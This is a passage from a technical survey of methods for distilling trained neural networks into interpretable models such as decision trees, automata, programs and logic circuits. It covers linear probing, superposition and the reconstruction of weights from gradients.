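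Under another distribution, most inputs might follow the longest path, so the search has to continue to the full depth r. For a balanced tree with 32 leaves, r is 5 and 2^r is 32. But a tree with 32 leaves can also be a single chain of tests, with r = 31, and then 2^r is about 2 billion. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether the property could give a running time polynomial in the depth.

The algorithm runs its probes on uniform inputs whatever the distribution D is, and uses samples from D only in phase 2. The activations must therefore encode the clauses even on inputs that D never produces. The definition requires this, since w·φ(x) must equal g(x) for all x. But if the bits in the training data were strongly correlated, most uniform inputs would be very different from the data, and training would not directly optimize the network to represent the clauses correctly on them.

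Exact equality is also a strong requirement for a trained network. Boix-Adserà defines an approximate version, in which the average squared error only has to be small, and states that the guarantees could be extended to it. Whether trained networks meet even this version is an empirical question.

### Testing the method on trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random decision trees over 100 bits, with five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. The networks were five-layer ResNets, in which each block of neurons adds its output to its input. Each network learned its tree from 100,000 random labelled inputs, or 1,000,000 for trees of depth 5.

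The implementation keeps the k clauses with the lowest error at each level, rather than using the theorem's error thresholds. It trains each probe for 100 steps on 1,000 samples and measures the error on 10,000 others. The choice of k therefore limits the search directly, and the true clauses aren't guaranteed to be among those kept.

| Depth | k | Agreement on the five trees | Average number of probes | Share of possible probes |
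|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 on all five | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 on all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 on all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 37,413 | 0.0015% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

Agreement is the fraction of inputs on which the extracted tree matches the tree that the network learned. In the last row, four of the five trees have an agreement of 1.00 and the fifth has 0.97. A leaf at depth 5 receives 1/32 of uniform inputs, or about 3%, so a tree with one wrong leaf would have an agreement of about 0.97.

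The results support the assumption, because the method recovered nearly every tree after probing a tiny share of the 2.5 billion possible clauses. But the probes didn't separate true clauses from false ones as cleanly as in the worked example. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 true clauses at any level, so k = 50 is enough to keep them all. Yet agreement at k = 50 was only 0.81 to 0.91, which suggests that some false clauses had lower errors than true ones. Raising k to 1,000 mostly solved the problem but required about 14 times as many probes.

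These are favourable conditions for the method. Every network had learned a function that a small tree can compute exactly, and the inputs were uniformly distributed in both training and testing. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments beyond synthetic data to future work. Le and Weber obtained weaker results when they adapted the method to small graph problems. With the simplest rules they tried, the source network was perfectly accurate, but the extracted model was right on only about 75% of inputs.

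### Do activations really beat queries?

With uniform inputs, Boix-Adserà's method can be compared with the query algorithm from Blanc and colleagues, which takes s^O(log log s) time for a fixed error. As *Open Problem* explains, a dynamic program from 2002 considers up to d^O(log s) clauses, and Blanc and colleagues shorten this list by following only the most influential bits. Boix-Adserà's probes shorten it further, to a polynomial number of clauses.

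But nobody has proved that queries can't do as well. *Open Problem* points out that a slightly stronger version of the result about influential bits would immediately give a polynomial-time query algorithm. So for uniform inputs, the activations have an advantage over the best known query algorithm, but a better one might remove it.

For arbitrary distributions, there is a proof that queries aren't enough, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. It might seem that networks with the linear representation property would be easier to query than other networks. They aren't, because every small tree is computed by some network that has the property. Such a network needs one neuron for each path from the root. For a path with k literals, the neuron computes

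ReLU(number of true literals − (k − 1))

A clause's neuron has activation 1 if all k literals are true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of the activations for the leaves marked 1. Every clause is now the activation of a single neuron, so τ is 1. An input makes at most r + 1 clauses true, one for each node on its path, so the norm of φ(x) is at most √(r + 1).

Requiring the property therefore doesn't rule out any function that a small tree can compute. A query algorithm can't see φ(x), so if it worked on every network with the property, it would work on every function with a small tree. Koch and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard.

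The exact statement of their theorem supports this conclusion. In the theorem, an algorithm can query a function on d bits and receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. The function has a decision tree whose size s is at most proportional to d, and the algorithm must return a tree of size s with error below some fixed constant. None of these conditions depends on how the function is implemented. The proof also never builds the network, because every query can be answered by checking a graph. The same reasoning applies to Koch and colleagues' later result, which lets the algorithm return a tree larger than s by a constant factor.

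Koch and colleagues' stronger result is that the problem stays hard even when the algorithm receives the function as a larger decision tree. This result doesn't apply to algorithms that read activations from a network with the property, because applying it would require supplying a network whose activations encode the paths of the smallest tree. In their construction, finding those paths means finding a small vertex cover, which is the hard problem itself. The activations make extraction easier because they already contain part of the answer, which training or some other process had to put there.

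However, the two theorems don't together establish a problem that can be solved in polynomial time with activations but not with queries, because the proof of hardness for queries relies on deep trees and the guarantee for activations is useful only for shallow ones. In the functions that Koch and colleagues use, every correct tree has a path that tests a whole vertex cover, and their graphs have only large vertex covers, so the trees are deep. Boix-Adserà's running time for arbitrary distributions is polynomial in 2^r, which is exponential for such trees.

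Query algorithms also do better on shallow trees than the general bounds suggest. Boix-Adserà compares the new method with earlier algorithms that take d^Ω(log s) time, but a tree of depth r tests at most 2^r − 1 different bits, which binary search can find with queries. An algorithm can then try each of these bits at the root, fix its value, and repeat in each branch. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* gives a time of 2^O(r²) for constructing a tree of depth r from its function. Finding the relevant bits adds a factor polynomial in d and 2^r. The resulting tree matches the function exactly, so this approach works for any distribution.

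For shallow trees, the remaining gap is between 2^O(r²) and a polynomial in 2^r. At depth r = 20, 2^r is about a million, while even 2^(r²/2) is about 10^60. But no proof rules out a faster query algorithm for these trees.

At the depths in Boix-Adserà's experiment, queries alone would probably have been enough to extract the tree. A tree of depth 5 tests at most 31 bits, which binary search can find in a few hundred queries, plus some random ones to get started. This reduces the number of possible clauses from about 2.5 billion to about 6 million. An algorithm could estimate the values of all 6 million from one shared sample of labelled inputs, then run the phase 2 dynamic program on the full list, without reading any activations. The probes reduced the list to about 539,000 clauses, but each of those required fitting a separate linear function. Boix-Adserà compared the number of probes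 only with an exhaustive search over all 100 bits, so the experiment is evidence that the trained networks encode the clauses, but it doesn't show how much time the activations save.

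## Do trained networks represent features linearly, as the method requires?

In Boix-Adserà's experiment, networks trained on small trees encoded most of the trees' clauses as weighted sums of activations. Whether we can expect the same of other networks depends on the "linear representation hypothesis", a name for several different claims.

The weakest claim is that networks represent some features linearly, and a strong one is that they represent all features linearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the weakest claim is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. They propose that every claim should specify the network, the layer, the feature, the distribution of inputs and the maximum error allowed.

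Boix-Adserà's theorem requires the activations to linearly represent every clause of one particular tree. If any clause is not represented this way, the theorem guarantees nothing, however many other features the network represents linearly.

The theorem doesn't need the further claim that the network uses the features when it computes its output. In the four-neuron network for the switch rule, the output doesn't depend on neurons C and D, but the algorithm needs C to read the clause "x1". To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and check that the output changes accordingly.

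### Features that linear probes can read

The idea of linear features became popular with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The pattern did not always hold, and Lee and colleagues report that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. In 2016, Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on vision models and found that they could extract features more easily from deeper layers, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng recount in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

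Whether a network represents a feature linearly can depend on how the feature is defined. In a 2023 study, Nanda and colleagues examined a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes that tried to tell black stones from white ones were right 62–75% of the time. Probes that instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true. Working out its colour from these two facts therefore requires an XOR, which a weighted sum of them can't compute.

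Boix-Adserà's algorithm tests only ANDs of input bits, so it could miss a tree that a network encodes in another form, as this model did with colour.

Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues examined how two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, represent relations such as "country and capital". The models tended to represent a relation linearly if its words often occurred together in the training data. The study found no linear representation for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If clauses behave the same way, the longest ones in a deep tree would be the least reliable, because few inputs make them true.

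How well linear probes work also depends on the layer. Another 2025 study in the survey tested six features, including truthfulness and sycophancy, and found that linear probes worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The main theoretical explanations for linear features cover only the last layer, and nobody has yet explained why the middle layers do better. Boix-Adserà's method reads every layer, so it can use features wherever they are. A distiller that reads only the penultimate layer to save time might miss features in earlier layers.

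### More features than neurons

A network can store more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time. Each feature gets its own pattern of activations, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In the smallest example, three features share two neurons, at most one feature is active at a time, and the four possible cases are equally likely:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
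|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 1 |

Garg and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. All three features here have "linear representation", because the activations are always the sum of the active features' patterns. A feature has "linear accessibility" if some weighted sum of the activations recovers it, and feature 3 lacks this property. A linear probe that outputs 0 for features 1 and 2 must give both neurons weight 0, so it also outputs 0 for feature 3. The best linear probe outputs a third of the sum of the two neurons' activations, with an average squared error of 1/12. A nonlinear rule, ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1), recovers feature 3 exactly.

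Boix-Adserà's property requires linear accessibility, so superposition could make the search discard a true clause. Feature 3 is active in a quarter of cases, like a clause with two literals, and the search rejects such a clause if its probe's squared error is 1/16 or more. Letting the probe add a constant would reduce the error for feature 3 only to 1/16, which is still too high.

Superposition can also raise τ, the bound on the size of the weights. Suppose a third neuron has activation 0.1 when feature 3 is active and 0 otherwise. A weight of 10 on this neuron recovers feature 3 with no error, but τ must then be at least 10. The limit on how many clauses can pass the probes grows with τ², so raising τ from 1 to 10 makes the limit 100 times higher. A smaller τ would leave some error.

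Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons are needed for linear probes to recover features stored in superposition. If there are m features and at most k are active at once, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to recover every feature to within a fixed error. Garg and colleagues proved that nearly this many are necessary. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

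Decision trees benefit much less from superposition, even though a balanced tree with a million leaves has about two million clauses and only 21 of them are true for any input. No leaf's clause is a weighted sum of the other leaves' clauses, so representing them all exactly takes at least one neuron per leaf. Allowing some error hardly helps. Boix-Adserà's limit on a probe's error is an eighth of the error from always predicting 0, which is already tiny because each leaf's clause is true for only one uniformly random input in a million. No two leaf clauses are true for the same input, so they are orthogonal as functions of the input, and the fractions of them that probes on m neurons can account for add up to at most m. Each probe must account for at least 7/8 of its clause to meet the error limit, so the network needs at least 7/8 as many neurons as the tree has leaves. A network can easily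 have enough neurons for a tree with 32 leaves, but it can't store a very large tree compactly.

### Circles and onions

Some features don't lie along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions and can't be split into parts that are independent or never occur together. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a long list of candidate directions, and grouped similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. Their experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day.

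Engels and colleagues note that a circle still lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of activation space, so in one sense it is linear. But it can fail Boix-Adserà's condition. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle and the activations contain no other information about the day. A straight line can separate Monday from the other six days, so a linear classifier can identify Monday with 100% accuracy. But no weighted sum of the activations equals 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day. Even with a constant added, the best one has a mean squared error of 4/49, compared with 6/49 for always predicting 1/7.

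High accuracy in a probing study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially when the feature is rare. For example, a probe that always outputs "false" for a clause with five literals is 97% accurate on uniformly random inputs.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a clearer exception. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. To find out how a network stored each symbol, they learned a way to edit its memory vector, then checked whether the network output the sequence with that symbol changed.

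| Size of memory vector | Accuracy on the task | Linear edit, single symbols | Linear edit, pairs of symbols | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks stored symbols at different magnitudes, much as the number 3.7 stores two digits at different scales. No single multiplier recovers the second digit from every such number, because the result also depends on the first digit. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations", since a reader has to peel off one layer to reach the next. In the largest networks, each position had its own set of directions. This suggests that networks tend to store features linearly when they have enough room, which would favour Boix-Adserà's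 method when a large network has learned a small tree.

It is less clear how often large language models store features in such ways. As of August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known pretrained language model with a nonlinear representation of a variable that affects its output, and counted the circles as linear. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which other researchers found for numbers and the periodic table. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong hypothesis as "almost certainly false" for transformers, the usual design for language models, but finds plenty of evidence that straight directions approximate some features.

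In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026), an independent researcher, raises the broader objection that activations may also encode how features combine, which a sum of separate features would miss. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on one layer of a model with 3 billion parameters, and it explained 86.4% of the variation in the activations. A second component, which predicted the remainder from the same features, reduced the error by 23.4%.

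However, weighted sums of the features supplied 95.5% of this correction, and products of features only 4.5%. Claflin also trained both components together and measured how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The weighted sums reduced this change by 50.9%, and adding the products raised the reduction only to 51.9%. These results show that most of what the autoencoder missed was linear.

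### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it might learn to compute a feature that the network doesn't represent in any useful sense. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels, which it can do only by memorising them. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on a real feature, such as a word's part of speech, its success on the real feature is weak evidence that the network represents that feature.

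Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list several later alternatives. Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity, instead of choosing one probe. Voita and Titov measured how compactly a probe and its errors could describe the labels, a measure that penalises memorisation. Others trained probes without labels. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the field never settled on an answer.

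None of these tests shows that the network uses the feature. In the switch network, C and D would easily pass a control task because they compute their clauses exactly for every input, but they have no effect on the output.

These problems matter less in Boix-Adserà's algorithm, which uses the probes only to choose which clauses to consider, and uses the network's outputs to choose which of those go into the tree. If a probe passes a clause that the network doesn't use, the algorithm takes longer but should still leave it out of the tree. If a probe rejects a true clause, the tree may be wrong, but comparing it with the network on new inputs will reveal this. For example, if the tree and the network agree on 300 new random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs.

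Researchers can check the tree by comparing its outputs with the network's, although this can't show that the network computes its answers in the same order as the tree. A researcher who uses a probe to test whether a language model internally represents a statement as false has no such check, because the model's output may not reveal that representation.

The limit on how many clauses can pass the probes holds for both trained and random networks, so a short list of passing clauses doesn't show that training put them there. Boix-Adserà's results all come from trained networks. Running the same search on untrained ones would show how much of the probes' success is due to training.

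### Why not use more powerful probes?

Sutter and colleagues show why replacing linear probes with nonlinear ones, which seems natural if some features are circular or layered, can make a successful match between a network and an algorithm meaningless. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for the part of the activations that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables, then replaces it with the same part from a different input. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm predicts.

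The researcher finds the right part by training an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

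They tested this on language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduced two people and ended with one of them giving something to the other, and the model had to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With nonlinear maps, the match between model and algorithm was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

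The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The nonlinear maps did poorly when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not used in training, so testing on new kinds of input would catch some false matches. Linear maps have problems too, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. It also finds that more flexible maps increase this risk, in one case making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

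Boix-Adserà's search also has a computational reason to limit the probes. Adding the product of every pair of activations to φ(x) would let a linear probe solve the superposition example, because the product of the two neurons is 1 only when feature 3 is active. With 1,000 neurons, this would add about 500,000 entries, so the computation would be slow but still polynomial. But many networks carry copies of the input bits in their activations, and the product of x1 and x2 is the clause "x1 and x2". With 100 bits and a constant, linear probes could use the products to represent all 19,800 two-literal clauses, so they could no longer rule out any of them.

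## Can the method extract anything richer than a decision tree?

A decision tree can't repeat a step, so a tree for a computation with a loop has to contain every path the loop could take. For some simple loops, even the smallest tree is enormous, and reading the network's activations can't make it smaller.

### A simple rule with no small tree

Le and Weber prove this for the question of whether a graph with vertices numbered 1 to n has a path of at most two edges between vertex 1 and vertex n. The input has one bit for each possible edge.

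Two rounds of a simple rule can answer it, with each vertex holding one bit. In the first round, each middle vertex sets its bit to 1 if it has edges to both vertex 1 and vertex n. In the second, vertex n sets its bit to 1 if it has an edge to vertex 1 or if any middle vertex holds a 1. Each vertex can use its own small decision tree for both rounds. The tree needs three leaves for a middle vertex, n for vertex n and one for vertex 1. For 100 vertices, that makes 395 leaves.

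A single tree that tests only edges needs at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, or about 2 × 10^17 for 100 vertices. The proof considers only graphs in which every edge touches vertex 1 or vertex n:

1. The answer is "no" if the direct edge is missing and every middle vertex lacks at least one of its two edges. That allows three of the four possibilities at each middle vertex, so 3^(n−2) graphs have the answer "no".
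2. A leaf can safely answer "no" only if its path has found the direct edge missing and one edge missing at every middle vertex. At most one edge per middle vertex is still free to vary, so the leaf covers at most 2^(n−2) graphs.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the minimum number of "no" leaves.

This bound applies only to trees that are right on every graph. If each edge is present with probability 1/2 and n is 100, a tree consisting of a single "yes" leaf is wrong on fewer than one graph in a trillion. Both answers can be common in graphs with few edges, but Le and Weber don't prove a bound for trees that are allowed some mistakes.

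### Distilling into a graph neural network

A graph neural network stores numbers for each vertex and updates them from the neighbours' numbers for a fixed number of rounds. Le and Weber's target model is a graph neural network with one bit per vertex and a decision tree as its update rule. It outputs vertex n's bit after l rounds. The source model can be any neural network that computes the same function.

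Boix-Adserà's method requires the activations to represent every clause on the tree's paths. Le and Weber instead use each clause as the update rule at every vertex, run all l rounds and read vertex n's final bit. Some weighted sum of the activations, with weights of norm at most τ, must equal that bit on every input. They call this condition "local-iteration alignment".

Like the tree method, their algorithm first probes clauses and then assembles trees from those that pass. But the second phase must choose the trees for all n vertices together, because changing one vertex's tree changes the bits that other vertices receive. It therefore considers every combination of one clause per vertex. For trees of size s and depth r, the stated running time is polynomial in s^n, 2^(nrl), the number of activations and the other quantities from Boix-Adserà's theorem.

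Le and Weber describe this as efficient only if the number of vertices and the number of rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow. Within those limits, it can improve on writing out all the rounds as one tree and applying Boix-Adserà's algorithm to it. That tree's depth could grow as r^l, which would make the running time exponential in r^l. With r = 10, l = 3 and n = 6, r^l is 1,000 and nrl is 180.

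Even so, the bound is often worse than listing every input. A graph with six vertices has 15 possible edges, so with six starting bits there are 2^21 inputs, about 2 million. For trees of depth 2 and six rounds, 2^(nrl) is 2^72. Fixing n normally fixes the number of inputs too, but Le and Weber also allow extra input bits that go directly to the trees, so the input can grow while the graph stays small. They conjecture that exponential dependence on n is unavoidable in a setting as general as theirs.

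The proof also appears to have a gap. To give each vertex its own tree, Le and Weber join the trees into one large tree that first tests the vertex's number, so every clause for vertex 2 includes the condition "this is vertex 2". If every vertex uses such a clause as its update rule, vertex n's bit is always 0, because vertex n fails that condition. A probe with all its weights at 0 predicts this perfectly, so every clause for vertex 2 passes, whether or not it belongs to the true tree. The same is true of the clauses for every other vertex except n. The proof limits the number of passing clauses by assuming that each one contributes a distinct product of input bits, but these clauses all contribute a constant 0. Without this limit, the stated running time doesn't follow.

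Le and Weber also tested whether trained networks meet their condition. They used graphs with six vertices, six rounds and a random tree for each vertex, and trained five-layer networks on the results. They then fitted probes for the clauses in the true trees, first with no limit on the weights and then with a maximum norm of 0.001.

| Tree depth | Network's accuracy | Probe error, no limit | Probe error, norm at most 0.001 |
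|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.21 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 88.5% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 78.4% | 0.06 | 0.22 |

These results are weak evidence for the condition. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, a constant guess of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the error of the unlimited probes at depth 3. The errors are lower for deeper trees, but longer clauses are usually true less often, which makes them easier to predict by guessing 0. The limited probes did much worse, but they can't have been the best available, because setting every weight to 0 satisfies any limit on the norm and gives an error of at most 1. A limit of 0.001 is also so strict that we can infer little from this failure about more moderate values of τ.

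The full distillation test used a simplified algorithm because the table for the second phase was too large even for six vertices. The extracted models were about 90% accurate at depth 3 and 75% accurate at depth 2. The depth 2 accuracy hardly changed even when the algorithm probed all 1,734 possible clauses, so missing clauses can't explain the errors. A more likely cause is the simplified assembly phase, which considered only two or three candidate trees per vertex.

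### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same step to each symbol of its input, updating a memory vector called the hidden state. A natural target for distilling such a network is an automaton, which has a finite set of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. For example, an automaton with two states, "odd" and "even", can track whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s.

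In 1996, Omlin and Giles extracted automata by dividing the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals and treating every combination as a possible state. Two intervals for each of 50 numbers give about 10^15 combinations. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead started with a single group of hidden states and split it only when necessary.

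Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by asking whether particular strings are accepted and whether its current guess is correct. Running the network answers the first question. The second is much harder, because two machines may differ only on rare strings, so Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to look for differences:

1. Treat each group of hidden states as one state, and follow the network's transitions to build a second automaton.
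2. Look for a string on which the two automata disagree, and run the network on it.
3. If the L* automaton is wrong, give L* the string as a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, split a group.
4. Stop when the two automata agree or time runs out.

They compared this with searching for counterexamples among random strings. The networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and each extraction had a 400-second limit. GRU and LSTM are two common designs for recurrent networks.

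| Network | Search method | Agreement with network on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

This is direct evidence that using a network's internal activations can speed up extraction, though random strings are a weak baseline because they almost never contain deeply nested parentheses. A query method that made small changes to known balanced strings might have found counterexamples sooner.

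The search also exposed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network correctly classified every training and test example of a simple email format, but it accepted "25.net" as an address. Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a useful automaton from that network within the time limit.

The method uses only counterexamples that it has confirmed against the network, so the extracted automaton never has more states than an exact description of the network's behaviour would need. This guarantee is partial, because the two automata may agree with each other while both differ from the network.

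### From hidden states to code

An automaton needs a separate state for every value it has to remember, so it can't keep a running total that may grow without limit, but a program can store the total as a number. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into short Python programs.

MIPS first trains the smallest recurrent network it can find that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. These labels turn the network's update rule into a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

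For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, the output and the carry. If c and d are the next two digits and b is the carry, the extracted program computes:

output = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method of column addition taught in schools. The computation needed to find the labels grows quickly with the number of bits, because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters. There are 24 ways for two bits and about 2 × 10^13 for four.

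MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that recurrent networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples and asked for code, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for MIPS's failures. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put wrong entries in the lookup table. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored continuous quantities that didn't form clusters.

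MIPS reads hidden states and weights but doesn't guarantee that its programs match the network. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that the addition program works for binary numbers of any length, but the network could still make mistakes on long numbers.

### Programs from transformers

More recent work has moved from recurrent networks to transformers. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between positions in a sequence, and small networks called MLPs then process each position separately.

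*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the MIPS approach by designing a transformer that is easy to convert into code. Each intermediate value is a separate number, so features can't overlap in superposition. Training gradually forces each attention head to copy a single value, and each small MLP usually has only two inputs. After training, the method checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. It then searches for a formula that fits each MLP's inputs and outputs. For a network that had learned the XOR of the last two bits, x and y, the extracted code simplified to x + y − 2xy.

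The resulting Python programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. The method reads attention patterns and intermediate values, but the only evidence for its programs comes from tests. It also can't convert an existing standard transformer, so a user has to train the special one from scratch.

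*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small GPT-2-style transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method first rewrites the network's weights as a RASP program, with a separate variable for each route information can take through the layers. The paper proves that this program computes exactly the same function as the network if a linear step can replace each layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the activations.

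The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the method turned a one-layer network into a 56-line program and a four-layer network into one with 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes parts of each program and checks whether the predictions change. This reduced both programs to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the one with the highest count.

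Only the long program has the exact guarantee. Huang and colleagues accept a short program if it matches all of the network's scored predictions on at least 90% of test inputs. In PAC-distillation terms, this allows an error of up to 10%, a limit tested on random samples rather than proved for the algorithm.

Extraction worked mainly on networks that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network had this ability and on 9 of 14 such formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on all six tasks and languages where no network had the ability. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that networks that generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs.

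But a failed extraction doesn't show that a network has no short program. The method extracted programs for parentheses nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep, yet failed at 3 levels because it couldn't replace the layer normalisation.

### Logic networks

A logic network is a circuit of AND, OR and similar gates, and can reuse one gate's result in several places. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, by Suh and Jha (2026), distils neural networks into such circuits. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of possible operations, so gradients can adjust it. After training, each gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight.

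This method uses only the source network's outputs. The circuit learns from the correct labels and the source's probabilities for each class, which contain more information than a label alone. Suh and Jha also describe a 2020 method by Brudermueller and colleagues that does use the network's internals. It fits intermediate models to the network's rounded activations, then compiles those models into a circuit. According to Suh and Jha, that conversion loses accuracy.

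Suh and Jha compared circuits trained with and without distillation on 20 tabular datasets. At least one of their four versions of distillation improved accuracy on each of 17 datasets, with the largest gain, 15.55 percentage points, on a liver disease dataset. But choosing the best of four test results for each dataset makes the method look more reliable than it is. Each version on its own beat ordinary training on only 9 to 11 datasets.

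The method has no guarantee, and these scores measure accuracy on the true labels instead of agreement with the source network. They still show that some circuits were poor copies. On the Letter dataset, the source was 97% accurate and the best distilled circuit only 75%, so the two must have disagreed often. Suh and Jha suggest that training the circuit to match the source's intermediate stages might help, but they haven't tested this.

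## What do gradients reveal that outputs do not?

An algorithm can estimate the input gradient from a network's outputs, so giving it the gradient directly mainly reduces the number of queries it needs. But the weight gradient contains information that the algorithm cannot get from outputs, no matter how many queries it makes.

### Recovering weights from input gradients

In the small switch network, A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), B = ReLU(x3 − x1) and the output is A + B. Suppose the network accepts fractional inputs. As t rises from 0 to 1 along the line (t, 0.5, 0.75), A switches on at t = 0.5 and B switches off at t = 0.75.

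| t | Active neurons | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | B | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | A and B | (0, 1, 1) |
| 0.75 to 1 | A | (1, 1, 0) |

The gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight, so it changes only when a neuron switches on or off. At t = 0.5 it jumps by (1, 1, 0), which is A's weight vector. At t = 0.75 it jumps by (1, 0, −1), which is B's weight vector with the signs reversed, because B has switched off. The position of a jump gives the neuron's bias. A switches when x1 + x2 is 1, so its bias must be −1.

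Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, use these jumps to reconstruct ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases:

1. Pick a random line through the input space. It almost certainly crosses every neuron's switching point.
2. Use binary search to find two nearby points with different gradients, then subtract one gradient from the other. The result is one neuron's weight vector times its output weight, with an unknown sign.
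3. Continue along the line until every neuron has turned up.
4. Query the outputs at some further points and solve a set of linear equations for the signs.

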